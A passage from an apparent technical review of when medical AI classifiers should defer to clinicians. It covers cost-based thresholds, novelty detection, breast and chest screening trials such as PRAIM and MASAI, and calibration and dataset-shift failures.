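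Matching the threshold to capacity is harder when people don't always act on an alert. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example with 100 people, whose chances of needing care are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. An alert raises the probability that a person requests an appointment from 10% to 60%. Flagging the 40 people at highest risk produces 30 requests. If the hospital has 40 appointments, ten go unused, so it should flag 60 people instead. If it has only ten appointments and assigns them at random, it should flag 30 people, because flagging more would add requests from people at lower risk, who would take appointments from those at higher risk.

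One adjustment helps far more than the other. Flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the number of people who need care and get it from 21 to 26, while flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. In a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that common thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. When each model used its best threshold, one with an AUROC of 80.6% could also outperform one with 82.6%, by up to 22.8%. These are the largest differences they found. In their main model, the hospital ignores risk when it allocates places, so a hospital whose clinicians see the riskiest patients first should lose less.

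*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) uses simulations of radiology departments to show that software that moves patients with one disease up the queue delays patients with conditions that no software looks for. When a hospital sorts its queue by risk, a patient with an urgent disease the classifier doesn't cover could get a low score and wait longer than they would have without it.

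### Different diseases and different clinics

A single threshold on the top probability is a poor fit for a classifier with many diseases. In the example that introduced softmax, a photograph got 84.4% for a mole, 11.4% for melanoma and 4.2% for basal cell carcinoma. An 80% threshold would accept "mole". But suppose missing a melanoma costs 200 reviews and missing a basal cell carcinoma costs 20. The expected cost of answering "mole" is then

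$$0.114 \times 200 + 0.042 \times 20 \approx 23.6 \text{ reviews}$$

Deferring adds one review, so the patient clearly should see a clinician. With this weighting of missed diagnoses against reviews, the system shouldn't answer "mole" unless the probability of melanoma is below 0.5%, however high the probability of a mole. Calling a mole a basal cell carcinoma might lead only to a small biopsy, so a much lower confidence could be enough for that answer.

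Separate thresholds can also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal in that case, and proposes one threshold per class. If a classifier tends to be overconfident about melanoma and underconfident about moles, separate thresholds can partly correct for both. But each threshold needs its own test cases, which are scarce for the rarer diseases.

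Prevalence changes the result even if the classifier and the disease stay the same. In the worked example, 1% of patients are ill, and the 0.5% threshold clears 70% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones. If a specialist clinic where 5% of patients are ill adopted the same system without adjusting it, it would clear 6,650 healthy patients and 25 ill ones out of every 10,000, five times as many misses as in the original example. A patient to whom the classifier gives a 0.5% risk would have a true risk of about 2.6% there, so the clinic would in effect be treating a miss as only 39 times as bad as a review.

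The clinic can correct this by multiplying the odds of disease by 5.2, the ratio of the odds of being ill in the two places. A displayed probability of 0.1% then becomes about 0.5%. To keep the trade-off at 200 reviews per missed diagnosis, the clinic should clear only patients whose displayed probability is below 0.1%. It would then clear about 3,800 healthy patients and five ill ones, so the same policy saves far less work where the disease is more common. The correction assumes that ill patients look the same in both places, which may be wrong if the specialist clinic sees more advanced disease.

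### Why an unseen condition can pass any confidence threshold

All these calculations assume that the patient has one of the known conditions or none at all. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show what happens otherwise. Even an ideally trained classifier reports the probability of each known class $y$ *given that the case belongs to a known class*:

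$$p_{\text{reported}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}(y)}{1 - p_{\text{true}}(\text{unseen})}$$

A classifier can report the same probabilities, 90% for a mole and 10% for melanoma, for two photographs with very different risks of error. Among patients whose images look like the first, 90% have a mole and 10% have a melanoma. Among those whose images look like the second, 9% have a mole, 1% have a melanoma and 90% have a disease that isn't on the classifier's list. "Mole" is wrong for 10% of the first group and 91% of the second, but no threshold on the reported probabilities can separate the two. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that any fixed threshold defers the wrong patients in some situations.

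The system therefore needs a novelty test as well. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to include one. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients with unseen conditions, and let $g$ measure how many times more common an image like this is among those patients than among patients with known conditions. Suppose it costs $R$ to defer a patient with a known condition, $U$ to label an unseen one, and $D$ to defer an unseen one. Comparing the average cost of answering with that of deferring gives the rule to defer when

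$$r + (U - D)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g > R$$

Here $r$ is the expected loss from answering if the patient has a known condition. When all errors carry equal loss, $r = 1 - p_{\max}$. If there are also no unseen conditions, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

The Google study used penalties of $R = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and $D = 0$. If 20% of patients have unseen conditions, the system should defer a patient with a top probability of 95% when $0.05 + 0.25g > 0.5$, which means $g$ must be above 1.8. For a patient with a top probability of 60%, $g$ only needs to be above 0.4. If only 2% of patients have unseen conditions, these thresholds rise to 22 and 4.9. The system should therefore require stronger evidence of novelty before deferring a patient when its answer is confident or when unseen conditions are rare in the clinic.

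A simpler design applies the tests separately and defers anyone who fails either one, but it can miss patients who narrowly pass both. For example, a patient with a top probability of 70% and a $g$ of 1 scores 0.55 under the combined rule and is deferred, but might pass two separate cut-offs. With separate tests, however, the clinician can see whether the case looked ambiguous or unfamiliar.

In practice, nobody knows $\pi$ or $g$, because the hospital has no representative sample of the diseases it hasn't seen. Developers use a novelty score in place of $g$ and have to guess how much weight to give the score.

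### What combining the tests gains and costs

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) frame the task as separating correct answers from both misdiagnosed known conditions and unseen ones. A score can be good at rejecting one and bad at rejecting the other. In a test by Franc and colleagues on handwritten digits, with letters as the unseen class, the best novelty score had an AUROC of 98.3%, against 93.6% for the top softmax probability. But when each score's threshold was set to accept 80% of the digits, the error rate among the accepted digits was about 14 times higher with the novelty score (0.19% against 0.014%).

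Combining nearest-neighbour distance with the softmax probability did at least as well as either alone on almost every measure, but on everyday photographs it reduced the error rate among accepted images only from 0.67% to 0.65%. The comparison also favours the combination, because a weight of zero would reproduce the softmax score and the researchers tuned the weight on validation cases that included unseen classes. A hospital would have to choose the weight without such cases.

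Jiang and colleagues found another reason to test separately whether the first answer is right and whether any candidate fits. A model that ranks diseases can give high scores to every candidate for one patient and low scores to every candidate for another. The gap between the top two scores removes this shared level, which helps to judge whether the first answer is right. With Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes from a patient's findings, accuracy was 29.0% in the 10% of very rare cases with the largest gaps, against 13.3% overall. But the shared level may indicate whether any candidate fits. When Jiang and colleagues deleted documents from a search system so that some queries had no right answer, the gap performed worst of three scores at identifying those queries, with AUROCs of 65% to 70%. They couldn't run this experiment on patient cases because the correct disease was always on the list.

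A novelty test also defers familiar patients who merely look unusual. Gogulapati measured this effect by adding a distance score to two confidence scores on photographs that all belonged to known classes. The AUROC for detecting errors fell from 92.4% to 88.1%, and coverage at the 5% error limit fell from 84.8%, the best result with confidence alone, to 80.6%. This fits the extended rule, in which novelty should have no weight when every case belongs to a known class. The study was small and used one network and a simple distance measure, so a better novelty score might reduce performance less.

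A novelty test can require many more reviews when it has to catch nearly every unseen condition. Google's skin ensemble deferred 61.4% of common cases to catch 95% of rare ones. If the hospital in the worked example added a test with that performance to its 0.5% threshold, about 4,260 of the 6,935 patients it had cleared would go back to a clinician, and the total number of reviews would be higher than with the 0.1% threshold and no novelty test. If there were also 50 patients with unseen conditions, and the classifier cleared 70% of them, as it does with healthy patients, the novelty test would catch about 33 of the 35 cleared, with roughly 130 reviews for each one caught. That is worthwhile for a hospital willing to do 200 reviews to prevent one miss. With ten such patients instead of 50, each catch would take about 640 reviews, and the hospital would do better to set a less sensitive novelty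 cut-off or leave the test out.

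## What thresholds have done in screening programmes

The largest tests of using a score to decide how much human reading an examination gets have been in breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. About six in every 1,000 women screened in Germany are found to have breast cancer, so most of the mammograms radiologists read are normal. Programmes can reduce this work by setting a threshold and having one radiologist, or none, read the mammograms that score as low-risk.

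### Clearing some mammograms and warning about others

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the second option for one of the two readers. They used software from Vara, a Berlin company that funded the study and employed several of its authors. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and two thresholds divide that range:

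- Below the lower threshold, the software reports the examination as normal. This is called normal triage.
- Between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without any suggestion from the software.
- Above the upper threshold, the radiologist still reads the examination first, but a warning appears if the radiologist calls it normal. This is called the safety net.

At their main setting, the developers set the lower threshold so that 97% of known cancers would score above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal examinations would score below it. The software would therefore clear about 3% of known cancers and treat 2% of normal examinations as suspicious. The developers then applied the thresholds to 82,851 past examinations from two screening sites that had not contributed training data.

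| Who decides (cancers above lower threshold / normals below upper threshold) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone, single threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, 95% / 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, 97% / 98% (main setting) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, 97% / 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |
| Both, 99% / 98% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

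The software alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the software and radiologist together were better on both than a radiologist alone. This is possible because the software decided only the cases it was most confident about, where its AUROC was 98.2%, compared with 95.1% on all examinations.

The two thresholds involve different trade-offs. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 62 of whom have cancer. Lowering the upper threshold from the 98% setting to the 95% setting finds about 1.4 more cancers and adds roughly 220 false alarms, about 150 for each extra cancer found. Lowering the lower threshold, so that 99% of cancers lie above it instead of 97%, finds about 0.7 more cancers. It also gives radiologists 1,850 more examinations to read and adds about 100 false alarms, because radiologists wrongly flag some of the normal examinations that the software would have cleared.

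The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every "normal" report and every warning, even when the software is wrong. Leibig and colleagues point out that a radiologist who corrected the software's errors would only improve the results. But a radiologist can also dismiss a correct warning.

The data were also limited to cancers that screening had found. A sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two readers and a consensus meeting found together. The simulation can't show how the software would have handled cancers that both readers missed.

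### When radiologists can overrule the software

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe German radiologists' use of a later version of the software. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all, so the tag saved time without reducing the number of readings. The median reading took 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds for one with no tag or warning.

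The safety net tests the simulation's assumption directly. Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls resulted in a diagnosis, compared with about one in seven in the group as a whole. Only longer follow-up could show how many cancers there were among the 1,156 cases in which radiologists rejected the warning.

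Radiologists also overruled the software in the other direction, recalling 1,905 women whose examinations it had tagged normal. Twenty of them had cancer, or one for every 7,745 examinations with the tag. A programme that left these examinations unread would miss one cancer for about every 15,500 readings and 94 unnecessary recalls it avoided. Some programmes might accept that, though the count leaves out any cancer that the software and both readers missed.

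The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. Radiologists working without the AI viewer found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate among those using the viewer. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination.

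That choice also complicates the main comparison, because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Without adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the comparison group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of readers and the software's tag, the AI group had 6.7 cancers against 5.7, and 37.4 recalls against 38.3. The gain in detection is fairly convincing, since it appears with and without adjustment and the 204 safety-net cancers account for most of it. The claim that recalls did not increase depends entirely on the adjustment.

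More than half of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that rise could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

### One reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial, which was randomised, tested the more cautious option. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the software, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the top 1%, radiologists are instructed to recall the woman unless the finding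 is an obvious false alarm. The software also marks suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher, and radiologists turn on these marks at the end of their own reading.

Screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 women in the group with standard double reading. The AI group had 1,110 recalls against 1,027, but almost all of the extra recalls were women who had cancer, since the AI group had only 7 more false alarms (772 against 765). Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a 44% difference.

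| | Readers for low-scoring examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 women, AI / standard | Recalls per 1,000 women, AI / standard | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, as carried out | Two | 6.7 / 5.7 | 37.4 / 38.3 | None |
| PRAIM, hypothetical | None | 6.7 / 5.7 | 32.6 / 38.3 | −57% |
| MASAI | One | 6.4 / 5.0 | 20.9 / 19.4 | −44% |

The hypothetical row shows what Eisemann and colleagues calculated would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. This is much weaker evidence than the MASAI result, although its workload and recall figures look better. Cutting two readers to one misses only the cancers that the second reader alone would have noticed, whereas with no reader, every cancer below the threshold goes undetected until it causes symptoms or the next screening finds it. The MASAI result therefore doesn't show that leaving mammograms unread is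 safe, even though the reductions in workload are similar.

In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group had fewer mammograms to read twice, but they also had risk scores and marks to help them. That help probably explains the extra cancers detected, since removing second readings can't by itself increase detection. A programme that adopted the threshold without the marks probably wouldn't get the same result.

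The hardest test of a screening method is the number of interval cancers, which women discover after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit, an 18% increase, was just below the 20% the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial met its target. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

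Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity was calculated as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening (338 out of 420 in the AI group), so overdiagnosis would raise it too. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that will be found in the standard group at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

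Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the trial reports them only descriptively.

### The same threshold in another programme

A threshold that worked in one programme may behave differently after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model with a ten-point scale. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, the update would roughly halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads, from 12.9% to 6.5%. But it would make almost no difference to interval cancers, which radiologists missed at screening. Both versions gave the top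 score to about 45% of these, so more than half would still get only one reader.

Scores can also shift when software moves to new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 past examinations from England's National Health Service, followed by a trial run at 12 sites in which the software did not influence care. The trial-run scores differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

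Sensitivities from different programmes are hard to compare. In the same study, the first radiologist found 43.7% of the cancers and the software 54.1%, compared with 87.2% and 84.6% in the German simulation. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study defined a missed cancer. The British researchers followed women for 39 months and included cancers that appeared later, which the German data left out.

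### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 1998, US regulators approved AutoPap, a scanner for Pap smears (slides of cells from the cervix), to screen slides and set aside up to a quarter of them without human review. Several groups have since tested whether software could do the same with normal chest X-rays.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, applied a commercial tool to X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 730 of the X-rays unremarkable and 1,231 remarkable, meaning they showed something worth reporting. The missed cases below are calculated from the sensitivity at each threshold.

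| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays missed | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets it clear about 15 more unremarkable X-rays for each extra miss. Lowering it further, to 98.0%, clears only about three more for each extra miss, so a hospital would seem to have little reason to do it.

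The tool's misses were also more serious than the radiologists'. When the researchers set the tool to the 87.2% sensitivity of the original radiology reports, each missed 158 X-rays, but 27 of the tool's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. The tool needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to bring its rate of critical misses down to that of the reports. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists' errors are less dangerous because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation. At 98.0% sensitivity, the tool still missed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, but it detected the tumour at 99.0%.

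*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off with another product at two Dutch hospitals. At a strict threshold, the software cleared 314 of 1,670 X-rays, including four with urgent findings, and would have reduced the number of X-rays to report by 15%. At the manufacturer's usual threshold, it cleared 753, including 28 with urgent findings, and would have reduced the number to report by 36%. It cleared none of the 19 X-rays with critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, at either threshold. The time saved would be smaller than these percentages, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read.

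Hospital patients are a hard population for this purpose because most of the Danish X-rays were abnormal. In routine preventive X-rays, the share with disease is between 1% and 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If 5% of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal and the Danish tool performed as it did in the hospitals at 99.0% sensitivity, it would clear about 4,475 normal X-rays and miss five abnormal ones. That is nearly 900 cleared for each miss, compared with about 29 in the Danish hospitals. However, the tool might not perform as well in screening, because abnormalities in people without symptoms tend to be subtler.

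Both hospital studies applied software to old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the result. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* adds that the United Kingdom has no framework for deciding who is accountable when an unread X-ray turns out to be abnormal.

### Abstaining on one finding at a time

An X-ray can show a clearly enlarged heart and a patch that may or may not be pneumonia. A system that abstains separately for each finding could report the enlarged heart and leave the patch to a radiologist. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Scientific Reports* study of this approach. The system gives each finding a probability and calculates its entropy, the measure Pacheco and colleagues used to look for unknown skin images. It abstains on a finding when the entropy exceeds a cut-off, which can be the same for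 all findings or different for each. With a cut-off of 0.72, for example, it abstains when the probability is between 20% and 80%.

On one large public collection of X-rays, answering 70% of the questions and abstaining on the rest raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for the four findings tested. The error rate fell by 25% to 36%. Together, these ranges imply that the error rate was still somewhere near 20% on the questions the system answered. The improvement also held in tests on X-rays from other collections.

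Entropy is a poor fit for dangerous diseases because it doesn't distinguish a likely "yes" from a likely "no". A 10% chance of a collapsed lung has the same entropy as a 90% chance, 0.47, so the cut-off above would let the system answer "no". If a miss is much worse than a review, the system should defer that patient. Separate cut-offs for each finding don't solve this, because each one is still symmetrical around 50%.

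Coverage of 70% may also save less than 70% of the workload. If the system abstains on 30% of answers for each of four findings, and the abstentions are independent, 76% of X-rays will have at least one finding for a radiologist to check. In practice, doubtful answers probably cluster in the same difficult images, which would lower that share, though not below 30%. The radiologist might save some time by checking only the doubtful finding, but would then be relying on the software for everything else in the image.

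*AdURA-Net* (2026) trains a chest X-ray model to answer "uncertain" as well as "positive" and "negative". Its definite answers were right 95.3% of the time. But the model recognised only 46.8% of the cases labelled uncertain in the dataset, and gave definite answers for the rest when it should have abstained.

### Images the software cannot grade

Software for diabetic eye screening often has an "ungradable" output for images too poor for any diagnosis. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 900 people with diabetes had their eyes photographed, and software looked for retinal damage without a specialist checking its answers. Among people whose photographs it could grade, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2018 that the software gave a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 participants with a usable reference diagnosis.

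Results can be much worse in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied Google's eye-screening software in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable. The study's rules sent these patients to an eye specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey and a day off work because of a blurred photograph. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist looked at the rejected images before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

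In that case, the lighting in the room partly determined the deferral rate, and changing the threshold for disease would not have helped. The change of rules worked better because it separated images the software couldn't read from patients who needed a specialist. Breast screening can make the same distinction with little extra work, since radiologists are already reading the images. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 examinations (0.6% of those in the AI group), which received standard double reading.

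### Diseases the trials did not count

A screening programme looks for one disease or a few, and its trials count the same diseases. A trial can therefore show that a threshold is safe for breast cancer without showing what happens to women with other conditions. MASAI, for example, excluded women who were recalled and then diagnosed with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that can appear on a mammogram as swollen lymph nodes. There were four in the AI group and one in the standard group, too few to support any comparison, and excluding them makes sense in a trial about breast cancer. A radiologist had read all five women's mammograms, but in a programme that left low-scoring mammograms unread, finding such a patient would depend on whether software designed to detect breast cancer gave her a high score.

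The chest X-ray studies give a clearer example, because their software infers that an X-ray is normal from the absence of listed findings. The Dutch researchers computed a "normality" score by subtracting the highest of ten abnormality scores from 100. A disease that resembles none of the ten can leave all the scores low and make the X-ray look normal. This may explain one of the four urgent misses at the strict threshold, a mass at the root of the left lung that a CT scan confirmed. The software checks for widening of the central part of the chest, but only in its upper portion, and Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the mass was outside that area. The Danish tool used 85 findings instead of ten, which should reduce the problem, but it also relied on the highest score, so it can still miss anything that is not on its list.

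Programmes could measure this by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared examinations and record every disease they find, including those the software doesn't cover. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 cleared examinations shows such a disease, radiologists would need to read about 30,000 of them without finding one.

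## When the confidence score misleads

A hospital that defers patients below 80% confidence assumes that diagnoses given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time, and that the system tends to be wrong about the patients with low scores. Either assumption can fail for one disease, hospital or group of patients even when it appears to hold on average across all patients.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

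The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, which fall in two bins. The first bin has 80 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 72 of them (90%) are right. The second has 20 predictions with an average confidence of 70%, and 10 of them (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

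The most common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-back cases. If the classifier is overconfident, $T$ is above 1. The photograph with scores of 2, 0 and −1 got 84.4% for a mole, and with a $T$ of 2 it would get 62.9%.

Recalibration changes what the percentages mean but does little to change which patients have the lowest confidence scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compares two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second squeezes the same confidences into the range from 90% to 100%, so that 80% becomes 98%. Their expected calibration errors are 2 and 45 percentage points, but both have an AUROC of 82% for separating right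 answers from wrong ones, because they rank the patients in the same order. An 80% threshold would defer nobody under the second model, but raising it to 98% would defer the same patients that the first model defers at 80%.

So a hospital needs good calibration to choose a threshold that weighs the harm of errors against the burden of reviews, but calibration alone doesn't make deferral more accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the ECE but brought selective prediction no closer to its best possible performance. Averaging several networks did help, because it changed how the images ranked by confidence.

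A low ECE can also hide overconfidence about a rare disease. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Its ECE is zero. But if 40 of the answers name a rare disease and only 24 of those are right, the classifier is 30 points overconfident about that disease. The other 960 answers offset this because 876 of them, about 91%, are right. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, since it uses one $T$ for every disease and the average is already correct.

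### Plain softmax against more elaborate scores

Unlike rescaling, switching to a different score could improve the order, but Bernhardt and colleagues found no alternative that consistently beat plain softmax at detecting misdiagnoses of known conditions. They compared nine scores, including softmax, on six medical datasets that ranged from tiny images of kidney cells to full chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The alternatives included averages over several networks, distances between a case and the training examples, and a second network trained to predict when the first is wrong.

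*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) similarly found that softmax performed best overall in a large comparison on general image datasets. *probly* (2026), which reports a newer test on everyday photographs, describes a single ordinary network as "highly competitive". Some methods beat it, but methods that train one network to output an uncertainty estimate directly did consistently worse.

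Bernhardt and colleagues warn that some apparent improvements in confidence scores come from the model making fewer errors. An average of five networks, for example, usually makes fewer errors than one network, which lowers its risk-coverage curve even if its confidence scores are no better at picking out the remaining errors. A hospital would still benefit from the lower error rate, but its deferral rule wouldn't necessarily work better.

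### Deferral on intensive-care records

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested whether deferral helps when a model checks each patient for many conditions at once. They used records and chest X-rays from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The models gave a separate probability for each of 25 conditions, from high blood pressure (44% of the training cases) to upper respiratory disease (6%). One model read only the records, another only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two in different ways.

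For each condition, the researchers removed the most uncertain patients step by step, as measured by entropy, and recalculated the AUROC for those who remained. "Selective AUROC" is the average over all the steps. If deferral worked as intended, selective AUROC should be higher than the ordinary AUROC.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 68.1% | 62.5% | 1.4 |
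| X-rays only | 65.4% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| MeTra | 70.7% | 66.1% | 2.3 |
| DrFuse | 72.6% | 67.7% | 2.5 |
| MedFuse | 73.9% | 70.5% | 2.1 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 73.9% | 70.5% | 2.0 |
| MedFuse trained with extra weight on rarer conditions | 74.2% | 76.4% | 4.9 |

Selective AUROC was lower for all five original models. With MedFuse, it rose for all nine conditions present in more than 23% of the training cases and fell for 15 of the 16 less common ones. The exception was conduction disorders of the heart, perhaps because many of these patients have a pacemaker that shows on the X-ray. The largest drop was for acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke), from 85.6% to 56.0%, while heart failure improved from 79.2% to 84.2%.

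Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence about the less common conditions. MedFuse's overall ECE was only 2.1 points, but it averaged 49 points when they calculated it separately for patients with each condition. Deferral tended to work worse for conditions with a higher ECE.

But a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same numbers. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke. The model gives 100 patients a 50% risk, and 50 of them have had a stroke. It gives the other 900 a 3.3% risk, and 30 have had one. The system defers the 100 patients at 50% first because they have the highest entropy. AUROC then falls from 79% to 50% because everyone left has the same score. The error rate also falls, from 8% to 3.3%, and a clinician sees 50 of the 80 stroke patients. Among the stroke patients alone, the ECE would be 67 points because the model gave each of them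 a risk far below 100%.

For a rare disease, then, deferring by entropy tends to send the highest-risk patients to clinicians, which is often what a hospital wants. The last row of the table fits this explanation. Giving rarer conditions extra weight pushes the predicted risk for high-risk patients past 50% towards a confident "yes", so the system keeps more of them. Selective AUROC then rises, although overall calibration gets worse. Lechuga López and colleagues report that the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. Their averages also include extreme settings where the system deferred nearly everyone, and they saw AUROC collapse there.

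The study still describes a real danger. In the example, the system confidently clears 30 stroke patients, and better calibration wouldn't help identify them because their data don't distinguish them from the 870 healthy patients with the same score. To learn how serious this danger is, a hospital would have to count the ill patients the system clears for each disease at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

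### Moving to another hospital

In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell follicular lymphoma from a harmless swelling of the lymph nodes that can look very similar under the microscope. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and took the average output as the answer and the variance as the uncertainty.

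For example, five runs on one image might give lymphoma probabilities of 97%, 95%, 99%, 96% and 98%. The variance is 0.0002, so the answer hardly depends on which parts of the model are switched off. Another image might get 90%, 40%, 70%, 20% and 80%, with an average of 60% and a variance of 0.068. With a cut-off of 0.03, the system would accept the first image and defer the second.

This worked well on slides like those in the training set. Lymphoma predictions tended to have lower variance than benign ones, so the researchers tried a separate cut-off for each. They then had to remove the most uncertain 23% of slides to reach perfect accuracy, down from 36% with a single cut-off.

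They then trained new networks only on slides from their own hospital in Toulouse. AUROC was 100% on other Toulouse slides but between 63% and 69% on slides from Dijon, where the laboratory prepared the tissue differently. A caption in the paper suggests that the second test set also included Toulouse slides, in which case the result for Dijon alone was probably worse. A variance cut-off of 0.03 rejected at most 10% of the Toulouse cases but more than half of the Dijon ones.

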